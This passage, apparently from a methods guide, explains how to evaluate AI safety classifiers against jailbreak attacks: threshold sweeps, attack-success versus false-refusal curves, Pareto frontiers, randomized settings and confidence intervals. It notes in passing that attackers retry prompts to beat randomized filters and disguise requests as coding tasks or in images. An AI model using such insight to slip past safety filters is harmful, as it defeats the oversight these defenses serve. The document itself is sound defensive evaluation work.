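The sweep needs one score per attack goal. If the classifier scores an answer token by token, the answer's score is the highest token score. If the attacker makes several attempts at a goal, the goal's score is the lowest among the attempts that produced a harmful answer. For example, if three attempts score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first two produce harmful answers but the third produces nonsense, the goal succeeds at every threshold above 0.4. A system with separate thresholds for prompts and answers needs a sweep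 over pairs of thresholds, which produces a cloud of points instead of a single curve.

The *det_curve* function in the programming library scikit-learn does the same counting but returns the miss rate. Multiplying the miss rate by the undefended model's ASR gives the defended model's ASR, provided the only attacks passed to the function are those that draw a harmful answer. The function sometimes omits the point where the classifier blocks nothing, so adding that point by hand is safest.

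#### Tied scores

No threshold can block one prompt and pass another with the same score. Suppose 30 of 5,000 benign prompts score above 0.99 and another 90 score exactly 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 takes the FRR from 0.6% to 2.4% in one jump. Code that plots a point after each prompt in the sorted list will draw points between these two rates that no threshold can reach. Their positions depend on the order of the tied prompts in the file, and if the attacks come first, the curve looks better than it is. An operator who wanted an FRR of 1% might pick one of these points, set the threshold to 0.99 and get 2.4%.

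Rounding scores to two decimals creates avoidable ties, and so does storing probabilities in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1. Logging the score as log-odds, before the software converts it to a probability, usually prevents these ties.

#### Steps, not slopes

The rates on a finite test set change only when the threshold passes a prompt's score, so the curve is a staircase. From each point, the curve runs horizontally to the right until it reaches the next point's FRR, then drops straight down. Its height at an FRR of 1% is the lowest ASR that the classifier can reach without refusing more than 1% of benign prompts. A sloping line between two points would include operating points that no single threshold produces.

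Reading rates off a sloping line between two thresholds can cause large errors. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) re-examined DonkeyRail, a public classifier that looks for copied text in order to catch instructions spreading from one AI agent to another. When no score equaled the requested threshold of 0.5, the published code read the rates off a straight line between the thresholds on either side. This affected all 21 published configurations. In one, the code gave a false positive rate of 0.500, while a direct count gives 23 false positives in 1,500 texts, a rate of 0.015.

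That configuration was a decision tree with a single split, so it could produce only two scores. Every threshold between them flags the same texts, so the true rate stays at 1.5%. A threshold at the lower score flags every text. A straight line from 1.5% at the upper score to 100% at the lower one passes through about 50% midway, which would explain the published figure. The error was much smaller for a configuration with continuous scores, 2.2% instead of 1.9%. Counting the texts at or above the threshold avoids the problem.

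### Three classifiers on one chart

In this invented example, three classifiers, A, B and C, screen the same model in turn. Testers run 500 attacks and 5,000 benign prompts against each. A and B give continuous scores, and the table shows three thresholds for each, strictest first. C outputs only yes or no.

| Operating point | Successful attacks (of 500) | Refusals (of 5,000) | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
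| A1 | 10 | 150 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| A2 | 20 | 50 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| A3 | 60 | 10 | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| B1 | 13 | 100 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| B2 | 30 | 40 | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| B3 | 45 | 10 | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| C | 28 | 60 | 5.6% | 1.2% |

On the chart, A3 and B3 are at the far left, with B3 directly below A3. Both curves fall steeply and flatten out toward the right, where A1 is the rightmost and lowest point. C is a single marker near the middle, a little above and to the right of A2.

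The curves of A and B cross. With only these thresholds, B has the lower ASR up to an FRR of 1%, A from 1% to 2%, B again from 2% to 3%, and A after that. Some of these crossings come from having so few thresholds. A full sweep would probably find thresholds between A2 and A1 with an ASR of around 3%, which would shrink B's lead there or reverse it. Three points per classifier fit in a table, but a chart should use every distinct score as a threshold.

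### Axes for low rates

If both axes run from 0% to 100%, all seven points fall in a box 3% wide and 12% high in the bottom left corner. Cropping the axes helps, but an FRR of 0.02% still looks almost the same as one of 0.2%, although the second means ten times as many false refusals.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 0.02% is as far from 0.2% as 0.2% is from 2%. This suits safety classifiers, whose rates can differ by factors of ten or more. It also magnifies noise at low rates, since one and two refusals in 5,000 prompts are as far apart as 100 and 200. A logarithmic chart therefore needs error bars or bands around the curves even more than a linear one does.

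In *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997) noticed the same crowding in speaker recognition, where the curves of good systems bunched together in one corner of the usual chart. They proposed the *detection error trade-off* (DET) plot, which has an error rate on each axis and a scale in *normal deviates*. The normal deviate $z(p)$ of a rate $p$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The deviate is 0 for a rate of 50%, about −1 for 16%, about −2 for 2.3% and about −3 for 0.13%.

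On this scale, many trade-off curves become nearly straight. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$, and attack scores follow one with a higher mean $\mu_1$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. At a threshold $t$, the false positive rate is the area of the benign curve above $t$, and the miss rate is the area of the attack curve below it. Their deviates are

$$z(\text{FPR}) = \frac{\mu_0 - t}{\sigma}, \qquad z(\text{miss}) = \frac{t - \mu_1}{\sigma}$$

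Adding the two cancels the threshold:

$$z(\text{FPR}) + z(\text{miss}) = -\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

The points for all thresholds therefore lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, and the line is closer to the lower left when the two sets of scores are further apart. If the standard deviations differ, the line is still straight but has a different slope.

With the ASR in place of the miss rate, the sums are −3.9, −4.1 and −4.1 for A1, A2 and A3, and −4.0, −4.0 and −4.2 for B1, B2 and B3. Both classifiers lie close to the same line on a DET plot, so they look almost equally good at separating attacks from benign prompts. The substitution works less well at lax thresholds, where the curve bends because the ASR levels off at the undefended model's rate instead of rising to 100% as a miss rate would.

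Logarithmic axes are easier to read when both rates are low, as they are on ordinary traffic. Normal-deviate axes are more useful when the rates range widely, because they spread out both ends of the range, while logarithmic axes squeeze the high rates together. On hard benign prompts, for example, one classifier may refuse 10% and another 80%.

A plot's axis limits can hide the most interesting points, those with very low error rates. Martin and colleagues cut their plots off at 0.05%, a limit they called somewhat arbitrary. Two of the four refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured in production traffic would fall below it. By default, scikit-learn's *det_curve.py* draws both axes from −3 to 3 normal deviates, which cuts off rates below about 0.13%, such as 5 refusals in 5,000 (0.1%).

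A count of zero cannot appear on either scale, because both the logarithm and the normal deviate of zero are minus infinity. The scikit-learn code replaces zero with a tiny positive number, which prevents an error but puts the point far outside the visible chart, so a reader could easily conclude that the classifier had no result there. It is better to reserve a narrow strip labeled "0" at the edge of the chart and put the point there with its count, such as "0 of 5,000". A line from the marker to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, here about 0.06% or 0.07% depending on the method, shows how high the true rate could plausibly be.

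### Classifiers with few scores or none

C has no curve because it has no threshold to move. An operator can only run it at its one operating point, switch it off, or refuse everything. Martin and colleagues required the systems they tested to give yes-or-no decisions as well as scores, and plotted each system's decisions as a single point.

C can be compared with A and B at C's FRR of 1.2%, where A's curve has an ASR of 4.0% and B's has 6.0%. C's ASR of 5.6% falls between them. *Gate AI* (2026), in which developers compare their own detector with its competitors, uses a similar method. When a competitor has a published false positive rate on a dataset, the developers adjust their detector's threshold until its rate matches. They warn that this makes their detector look slightly better than it is, because they choose the threshold on the same prompts they use to score it.

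Many classifiers return more than a yes-or-no verdict but less than a continuous score. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) note in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that commercial services often return categories such as low, medium and high, or whole numbers from 0 to 7. Eight possible scores allow at most seven operating points besides blocking everything and blocking nothing. The classifier Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, which gives it two. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Iris Content Guard* on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. Blocking requests labelled controversial or unsafe would have stopped 29.3% of the safe requests and, as the F1 scores imply, about 86% of the harmful ones. Blocking only those labelled unsafe would have stopped 5.9% of the safe requests and, by the same calculation, about 50% of the harmful ones, and the labels allow no setting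 between the two.

If the classifier is a language model that writes its verdict as a word, an evaluator can often still recover a score. Ovalle and colleagues divided the probability that the model gave to the "harmful" verdict by the total probability of the two verdicts. This requires access to the model's token probabilities.

Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) studied whether models' answers are correct and found that precision and recall moved in steps when a model rated its own answers, because the ratings took only a few values. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence had zero recall on several datasets at a false positive rate of 1%.

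### Why default thresholds mislead

Most classifiers come with a default threshold, often 0.5, and many published comparisons use it. But a threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one classifier and lax for another. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, the default decisions flagged from 4.8% to 29.3% of safe requests, depending on the classifier. Tasawong and colleagues found that the F1 of two classifiers, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold near 0.1, so testing them at 0.5 made them look worse than they were. The F1 of a general-purpose model that they used as a classifier hardly changed with the threshold.

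The effect can be large. Ovalle and colleagues at the AI company Reflection compared their classifier, Iris Content Guard, with other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that reasons before giving its verdict. Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on requests. The default detection rates in the table are implied by the F1 scores.

| Requests | Iris Content Guard | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
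|---|---|---|
| F1 at the default decision | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Safe requests flagged by default | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests caught by default | about 91% | about 87% |
| Caught when flagging at most 10% of safe requests | 88.6% | 87.3% |
| Caught when flagging at most 5% of safe requests | 78.6% | 46.6% |

At the 10% limit there is still little between them. At 5%, Iris Content Guard misses 21% of harmful requests and DeepSeek misses 53%.

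A 5% limit on false refusals allows 85 flagged safe requests. DeepSeek flagged 148 by default, so its threshold had to rise until it stopped flagging at least 63 of them. It then also stopped flagging about 600 of the roughly 1,290 harmful requests it had been catching. Iris Content Guard had to stop flagging more safe requests, at least 114, but missed only about 180 more harmful ones as a result.

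DeepSeek lost so many correct detections because its scores were bunched near 0 and 1. Nearly everything it flags scores close to 1, including the benign prompts it flags by mistake, so a threshold high enough to release those prompts also releases many of the attacks it caught. On a chart, such a classifier's curve rises steeply just to the left of its default point. A histogram of the scores, with attacks and benign prompts in different colors, shows the same problem before anyone draws a curve.

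The default comparison can even rank classifiers in the wrong order. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open classifier from OpenAI, had an F1 of 76.5%, 12 points below DeepSeek's, but at the 5% limit it caught 66.1% of harmful requests, nearly 20 points more than DeepSeek.

The developer of the winning classifier produced these figures on its own test and under its own content policy, so the size of the lead may differ on other data. On public benchmarks filtered to agree with that policy, Iris Content Guard's average request F1 was about the same as that of DeepSeek and another general-purpose model. The drop at low false positive rates is better supported, because other researchers have found it too. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a reasoning classifier with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth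 of its recall.

Chegini and colleagues traced the bunching to the models' reasoning. They stopped models after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. It rose from 9% to 99% for one harmless text, and on average it rose steadily for the texts that the models wrongly flagged. By the time a model writes its verdict, the preceding text has made that verdict nearly certain, whether or not it is right. At a false positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it, although reasoning raised accuracy overall. Combining the scores with and without reasoning kept most of both advantages.

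Less reasoning does not help every model. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests at the 5% limit, lowering the reasoning setting increased the share of harmful requests that DeepSeek caught from 46.6% to 55.1%, but for GLM-5.3-Flash, another general-purpose model, the share fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. The only way to find out how a classifier behaves at low false refusal rates is to draw its curve there. Comparisons should use the same FRR for every classifier, and the curves should mark the default settings for readers who plan to use those settings.

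### Old attacks at new thresholds

The sweep treats the attacks as fixed, although attackers try to get low scores. Treating benign prompts as fixed is reasonable because ordinary users aren't trying to do this.

Suppose red teamers collected the 500 attacks while A was running at threshold A2, and 20 succeeded. Replaying them at the stricter A1 gives 10 successes, because the other 10 scored between the two thresholds. But the people who wrote the 10 prompts that A1 blocks stopped rewriting once they got past A2. They would have kept going against A1, and some would have found a version that passed. Any prompt that passes A1 also passes A2, so red teamers should not succeed more often against A1 with the same effort. The real ASR at A1 is therefore probably between the replayed 2% and A2's 4%.

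The replay can also underestimate attack success at a laxer threshold. Disguising a request often makes the answer less useful, as Sharma and colleagues' red teamers seem to have found. Attackers facing A3 would need less disguise, so they might ask more directly and succeed more often than the 12% in the table.

Multi-turn conversations add another difficulty, because an attacker whose first message is blocked will write a different second message from one who gets an answer. A log recorded with blocking switched off contains only conversations in which nothing was blocked, so the sweep cannot reconstruct what an attacker would have written after a block.

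A chart can use a solid marker for the threshold that the red teamers attacked and a dashed line for the rest of the curve, which comes from replaying those attacks. If an operator plans to run the classifier at a threshold far from the one attacked, a short round of fresh attacks at the planned threshold will give a better estimate of the ASR than any number of replays.

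## Finding the dominated classifiers

A threshold sweep can give each classifier thousands of operating points. A short algorithm finds the ones on the Pareto frontier:

1. Sort all the points by FRR, lowest first. If several share an FRR, put the one with the lowest ASR first.
2. Go through the list and keep track of the lowest ASR so far.
3. Keep a point if its ASR is below that figure, and discard it otherwise.

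```
sort points by (FRR, ASR)
lowest = infinity
for p in points:
    if p.ASR < lowest:
        keep p
        lowest = p.ASR
```

Every earlier point in the list has an FRR at least as low as the current point's. If one of them also has an ASR at least as low, it either dominates the current point or equals it on both rates. Later points cannot dominate the current point, because they have a higher FRR, or the same FRR and an ASR that is no lower.

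For the three invented classifiers, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Point | FRR | ASR | Lowest ASR so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 0.2% | 9.0% | none | keep |
| A3 | 0.2% | 12.0% | 9.0% | discard (B3 dominates it) |
| B2 | 0.8% | 6.0% | 9.0% | keep |
| A2 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | keep |
| C | 1.2% | 5.6% | 4.0% | discard (A2 dominates it) |
| B1 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | keep |
| A1 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% | keep |

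C's removal is provisional, since A2's lead of 20 successful attacks to 28 still needs a significance test.

Points with identical rates do not dominate each other, but the code keeps only the first, so it helps to record the names of both. The comparison should use exact rates rather than rounded ones. If B3 had refused 11 benign prompts and A3 had refused 10, both would round to an FRR of 0.2%, and the code would wrongly discard A3.

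Comparing every pair of points gives the same frontier but takes longer. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, notes that with two or three measures, the frontier of $N$ points can be found in time roughly proportional to $N \log N$. For a few dozen points, either method is instant.

### Points, classifiers and budgets

Classifier A remains a candidate even though A3 is dominated, because A1 and A2 are still on the frontier. Neither A nor B dominates the other as a whole, since their curves cross.

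C has only one operating point, and A2 dominates it, so C is eliminated. A classifier with an adjustable threshold is eliminated only if it is dominated at every threshold, though not necessarily by the same classifier each time. Suppose a classifier D has two settings, one with an FRR of 0.3% and an ASR of 10%, the other with an FRR of 1.2% and an ASR of 5%. B3 dominates the first and A2 dominates the second. An operator who can use both A and B has no reason to consider D, but an operator who can't use A might still want D's second setting, because no setting of B in the table dominates it.

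A refusal budget can also rule out a classifier that has points on the frontier. With a budget of 0.8%, an operator can use A3, B3 or B2. B3 dominates A3, which rules out classifier A. With a budget of 1%, A2 becomes available and has the lowest ASR of the available points. A full sweep would give A more thresholds between A3 and A2, so A might overtake B at a budget slightly below 1%.

*Blind, Not Weak* includes a real case. The researchers swept the thresholds of five guards, each protecting the same model on its own, and found the lowest best-of-suite ASR within three refusal budgets. The FRR comes from hard benign prompts, about 26% of which the model refuses without any guard. Three of the guards show the crossing:

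| Refusal budget | LlamaGuard-3 | Qwen3Guard | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 57% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 57% | 68% | 65% |
| 60% | 57% | 57% | 56% |

At a 35% false refusal budget, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard are useless because the only thresholds that keep them within it block nothing, which leaves ASR at the undefended model's 89%. At a 60% budget, ThinkGuard is nominally ahead of LlamaGuard-3, by one goal in a hundred. An operator with a budget of 50% or less can ignore this crossing of the two curves.

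### The convex hull

Some points on the frontier can be poor choices. Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, showed how to combine classifiers so that the result does at least as well as the best of them, however serious each type of error is and however common each class is. Their method uses the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. On a chart of ASR against FRR, only the hull's lower left edge matters.

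The hull is relevant because an operator can choose between two settings at random for each request. If a share $q$ of requests gets the stricter setting and the rest get the laxer one, the average rates are

$$\text{FRR} = (1-q)\,\text{FRR}_{\text{lax}} + q\,\text{FRR}_{\text{strict}}, \qquad \text{ASR} = (1-q)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{lax}} + q\,\text{ASR}_{\text{strict}}$$

Varying $q$ from 0 to 1 reaches every point on the straight line between the two settings. Sending 25% of requests to B3 and 75% to A2 gives an FRR of 0.25 × 0.2% + 0.75 × 1.0% = 0.8%, the same as B2's. The ASR is 0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 4% = 5.25%, which is lower than B2's 6.0%, so B2 is on the frontier but not on the hull.

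Comparing slopes also rules out B2. Each extra percentage point of FRR lowers the ASR by 5 points from B3 to B2, but by 10 from B2 to A2. On a hull, these reductions must shrink from left to right, so the algorithm removes any point where they grow. After each removal, it rechecks the point before it, since that point's neighbor has changed. B3, A2, B1 and A1 remain, with reductions between them of 6.25, 1.4 and 0.6 points per percentage point of FRR.

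Provost and Fawcett proved that if each kind of error has a fixed cost, one of the hull's corners always has the lowest expected cost, so randomizing is unnecessary. Either B3 or A2 has a lower expected cost than B2, depending on the ratio of the two error costs. A whole classifier can be ruled out this way. In one of their examples, every point on one classifier's curve lies inside the hull formed by two others, so that classifier never has the lowest expected cost.

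An operator with a firm refusal budget has a reason to randomize. With a budget of 0.8%, B2 is the best single setting, but the random mixture would stop about four more of the 500 attacks. Provost and Fawcett showed that such mixtures do at least as well as any known classifier under a limit on false positives. However, their proof assumes that each case is classified once, while an attacker can send the same prompt again.

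### Random mixing against an attacker who retries

Suppose each request gets the laxer setting with probability $\lambda$, independently of earlier requests, and that a given prompt always has the same result at a given setting. Let $b$ be the share of attack prompts that succeed at both settings, $l$ the share that succeed only at the laxer one, and $s$ the share that succeed only at the stricter one. An attacker who sends a prompt $k$ times has a chance of $1-(1-\lambda)^k$ of drawing the laxer setting at least once, and of $1-\lambda^k$ of drawing the stricter one. Therefore

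$$\text{ASR}_k = b + l\left[1-(1-\lambda)^k\right] + s\left[1-\lambda^k\right]$$

If the two settings are thresholds of the same classifier, any prompt that passes the stricter one also passes the laxer one. Then $s$ is zero and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{ASR}_k = \text{ASR}_{\text{lax}} - (\text{ASR}_{\text{lax}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{strict}})(1-\lambda)^k$$

B3 and A2 belong to different classifiers, but suppose for now that every prompt that beats A2 also beats B3. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the ASR rises as follows:

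| Tries | Mixture of B3 and A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| No limit | 9.0% | 6.0% |

B2 always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it. The mixture loses its advantage on the second try, and its ASR ends up equal to B3's.

The mixture can do even worse if the two classifiers miss different attacks. If none of the 20 attacks that beat A2 were among the 45 that beat B3, the mixture's ASR would be 7.7% after two tries and 13% in the long run. The long-run ASR is higher than that of either setting alone because the attacker eventually gets to try both.

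Retries help ordinary users too. Someone who gets a false refusal from A2 may get an answer on the next try, so the per-user FRR falls toward B3's if everyone keeps trying. But attackers are likely to be more persistent than ordinary users.

The mixture would keep its advantage over B2 against an attacker who writes a new prompt for each try, if every try at every goal had the same independent chance of success. With chances of 5.25% against the mixture and 6% against B2, the ASR after ten tries would be about 42% for the mixture and 46% for B2. But attackers can resend the same prompt instead, and will do so if they suspect that the settings are random.

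Assigning each account permanently to one setting would stop attackers from getting a new draw with every request. The number of tries $k$ would then be the number of accounts the attacker can open. Basing the draw on the prompt's text is weaker, since adding a space would produce a new draw. Unless new draws are hard to get, an operator with a budget of 0.8% should run B2, and the chart should show the stepped frontier instead of the hull.

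### What the summary areas hide

The usual way to summarize a whole curve in one number is the *area under the curve* (AUC). For a classifier's scores, the AUC equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a chart's vertical axis shows the miss rate, the area under that curve is one minus the AUC, so smaller is better. If the vertical axis shows the ASR, the area is the average ASR over all false refusal rates.

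That average includes many rates at which nobody would run a classifier. A *partial area* covers only a chosen range, but then the winner can depend on the range. The table shows the average ASR of A and B, with each curve drawn in steps from its three thresholds:

| FRR range | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 100% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.2% to 3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 1% to 3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |

A has the lower average ASR over the widest range, but more than 90% of the area under each curve there lies above an FRR of 3%. That range also exaggerates A's lead, because a full sweep would bring both curves down toward zero on the right. B has the lower average from 0.2% to 3%, and A has the lower average from 1% to 3%. None of these averages shows that the curves cross, and B's lower average from 0.2% to 3% would mislead an operator with an FRR budget of 1%, where A's ASR is 4% and B's is 6%.

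A detector can have an AUC above chance and still do much worse than chance at low false positive rates. *Blind, Not Weak* reports an AUC of 0.515 for a detector that compares images before and after removing noise, but the detector flagged only 1% of attacks at the threshold that flagged 5% of benign images. The researchers later found mistakes in their implementation, so these figures are weak evidence about the method itself, but they still show how AUC can hide this kind of failure.

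*Hypervolume*, a common measure in optimization, can summarize several classifiers at once. It is the area between the frontier and a *reference point* that is worse than every measured point on both rates. A larger area is better. Adding a point always increases the area if no other point dominates it, and otherwise has no effect. Adding C to a set that contains A2 therefore leaves the area unchanged, because A2 dominates C.

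The choice of reference point can determine which classifier has the larger hypervolume. With the reference at an FRR of 4% and an ASR of 15%, B has a hypervolume of 39.2 and A has 37.4, in squared percentage points. Moving the reference to an FRR of 10% gives A 115.4 and B 113.6.

Hypervolume also depends on the scale of each measure. In Watanabe's example, a top 1% result on one measure barely changes the hypervolume, but a top 1% result on the other multiplies it by 10.9, because the first measure varies over a far narrower range. False refusal rates have the same problem. With the reference point at 100% on both rates, halving an FRR of 1% increases the hypervolume of a single point by about 0.5%, while halving an ASR of 40% increases it by a third. Watanabe recommends a tight reference point, which for safety classifiers could be set at the refusal budget and the highest tolerable ASR.

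A curve that is lower than another everywhere scores better on all of these measures. But a curve can have a better area without being lower everywhere, so a better area does not show dominance.

### A published frontier with a gap

The frontier in *Blind, Not Weak* shows how much can depend on which systems are in the comparison. The researchers tested five guards in three arrangements. The guard either worked alone, or screened a plain-English restatement of the request that the protected model had produced from its text and images, or screened both the restatement and the text from before the restating step. These 15 configurations, the undefended model and two published defenses make 18. Four are undominated:

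| Configuration | ASR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the prompt five times and takes a vote | 81% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 66% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard-3, screening both texts | 49% | 33% |
| WildGuard, screening both texts | 43% | 84% |

The researchers later switched to a more balanced set of benign prompts but did not rerun the two published defenses, which is why their other count is 4 of 16. In that count, the undefended model, with an ASR of 89% and an FRR of 26%, replaces SemanticSmooth on the frontier. The undefended model had been off the frontier only because SemanticSmooth's FRR was about two percentage points lower.

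A frontier this small could arise by chance. If 18 points had random and unrelated rates, the $i$-th point in the sorted list would have a $1/i$ chance of having the lowest ASR so far, so the expected number on the frontier would be $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/18$, or about 3.5. The positions of the four points are more informative. Raising the refusal budget from 30% to 35% lowers the best available ASR from 66% to 49%, but raising it further to 80% does not lower the ASR any more.

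This leaves a gap between FRRs of 33% and 84%. A new design in the gap would join the frontier if its ASR were below 49%, so it would not need to be much better than the existing ones. The upper end of the gap is uncertain. In two repeat runs, WildGuard's ASR in this arrangement was 46% and 51%. Qwen3Guard's was 45% both times, with an FRR of about 80%, so Qwen3Guard would probably have replaced WildGuard on the frontier.

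The gap is fairly good evidence that adjusting these systems will not help much. Besides sweeping the guards' thresholds, the researchers tried changing the instructions for the restating step, using a model ten times larger for that step, and restating only requests that contained images. None of these changes achieved both a low ASR and a low FRR.

It is much weaker evidence about designs they had not tried, as one of their experiments showed. Across two protected models, all 30 of their guard configurations had an ASR above 40%. They then put SemanticSmooth behind WildGuard, with WildGuard screening both texts. The ASR fell to 30% and the FRR stayed at 84%, so the combination dominated WildGuard's point in the table.

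The combination probably worked because the two defenses fail on different attacks. SemanticSmooth cut the success rate of an attack disguised as a coding task from 59% to 2%, while WildGuard, screening only the restatement, left it at 46%. WildGuard did far better against most of the attacks hidden in images. The researchers tested the combination with only one guard and one protected model, and it still refused most of the benign prompts. Even so, anyone trying to fill a gap like this should probably start with defenses that make different mistakes.

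### Adding a third axis

Dominance also depends on which quantities are on the axes. *Blind, Not Weak* describes one rewording of the restating instructions as dominated because it made WildGuard block slightly fewer attack prompts (61.2% instead of 62.6%) and more benign ones (68% instead of 55%). The same rewording is not dominated on ASR and FRR, because it lowered the ASR from 45% to 39% while raising the FRR from 63.5% to 75.5%. This ASR is a best-of-suite rate over nine attacks, so it can fall even when the average block rate does not rise.

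If operators also care about compute or delay, one point dominates another only if it is no worse on that measure too. Suppose classifier A adds 20% to the compute needed to answer a request, B adds 10% and C adds 1%. A2 has a lower ASR and FRR than C but uses more compute, so C returns to the frontier. A3 stays off the frontier because B3 has the same FRR and a lower ASR, and uses less compute.

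Counting model calls also changes which of the 18 configurations are dominated. On the two error rates alone, SemanticSmooth dominates both the undefended model and ECSO, the other published defense, which converts images to captions. Both return to the frontier when calls are counted, because SemanticSmooth calls the protected model five times per prompt and makes ten further calls to other models, while ECSO calls the protected model about twice and the undefended system calls it once. ECSO is still a poor choice, with an ASR of 86% and an FRR of 27%. LlamaGuard-3 alone has an ASR 20 points lower and an FRR about one point higher, and needs about one call to the protected model plus one to the guard.

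Adding an axis can make a dominated point non-dominated because of a trivial difference. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings, measuring the success rates of two kinds of attack, the share of answers to benign prompts that were flagged as harmful (not the share refused), and delay. With the filter at its "mild" setting, adding one instruction against jailbreaks raised the success rate of malware requests from 44% to 46% and left the other two rates unchanged, so the version without the instruction dominates on those three rates. The version with it was about 0.4 seconds faster on average, out of more than 8 seconds, so it is no longer dominated once delay counts. Both differences could be chance, and the one in malware requests amounts to one prompt in 50.

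More axes leave more points on the frontier even when the measurements are pure noise. For 18 random points, the expected number on the frontier rises from about 3.5 with two axes to about 7 with three. If the operator has a firm limit on cost or delay, it is usually clearer to remove every configuration that exceeds the limit and compare the rest on ASR and FRR. A third axis makes sense when the operator would accept more errors in exchange for a cheaper or faster system.

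## Putting confidence intervals on points and curves

A2 removed C from the frontier because 20 of 500 attacks succeeded against A2 and 28 against C. Both counts depend on which 500 attacks the testers collected. A classifier's true ASR is its rate over all the attacks the testers might have drawn. If A2's true ASR is 4%, a new set of 500 attacks from the same source would give between 12 and 28 successes about 95% of the time, so A2 could have had C's count. Every point on the chart estimates two true rates, the ASR and the false refusal rate.

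The relative precision of a low rate depends mainly on the number of events and much less on the number of prompts. Chance typically moves a small count by about its square root, which is 4 or 5 for 20 successes and about 3 for 10 refusals. B3's FRR, based on 10 refusals in 5,000 prompts, is therefore less certain relative to its size than A2's ASR, based on 20 successes in 500 prompts.

### The interval around one rate

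A *95% confidence interval* is a range that comes from a method which covers the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For rates, the usual choice is the *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it for the share of unsafe answers. With $x$ events in $n$ trials, a measured rate $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95%, its midpoint and half-width are

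$$\text{midpoint} = \frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2}, \qquad \text{half-width} = \frac{z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

For A2's ASR, $x$ is 20 and $n$ is 500, which gives

$$\frac{20 + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{19.2 + 0.96}}{503.84} \approx 0.0435 \pm 0.0175$$

The interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%. The same calculation gives the other intervals in the table.

| Point | ASR | 95% interval | FRR | 95% interval |
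|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 4.0% | 2.6% to 6.1% | 1.0% | 0.76% to 1.32% |
| C | 5.6% | 3.9% to 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.93% to 1.54% |
| B3 | 9.0% | 6.8% to 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.11% to 0.37% |

The intervals of A2 and C overlap on both rates, but the two may not be equally good. A test on the prompts where they disagree is more sensitive than checking whether the intervals overlap.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the *normal* or *Wald* interval:

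$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval computes the standard error as if the measured rate $\hat p$ were the true rate, which makes the error look too small when $\hat p$ is close to zero. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate $p$ within $z$ standard errors of $\hat p$, using the standard error at $p$. Its ends are therefore the two solutions of $(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2p(1-p)/n$, as *Cortex* (2026) notes in a report on coding agents.

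With 2 successes in 500 attacks, the normal interval runs from −0.15% to 0.95%, and the Wilson interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. When the observed rate is 0% or 100%, the normal interval shrinks to a single point. *LatentMD* (2026) gives the example of 180 failures in 180 trials, where the normal interval is just 100% and the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the Wilson interval covered the true rate about as often as it should even in small samples, while the normal interval did not.

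#### When to use the exact interval

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. It excludes a true rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% and usually higher. The interval is 2.5% to 6.1% for A2 and 3.8% to 8.0% for C, so with counts like these the choice of interval hardly matters. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) chose the Wilson interval because it is narrower and still behaves well for rates near 0 and 1.

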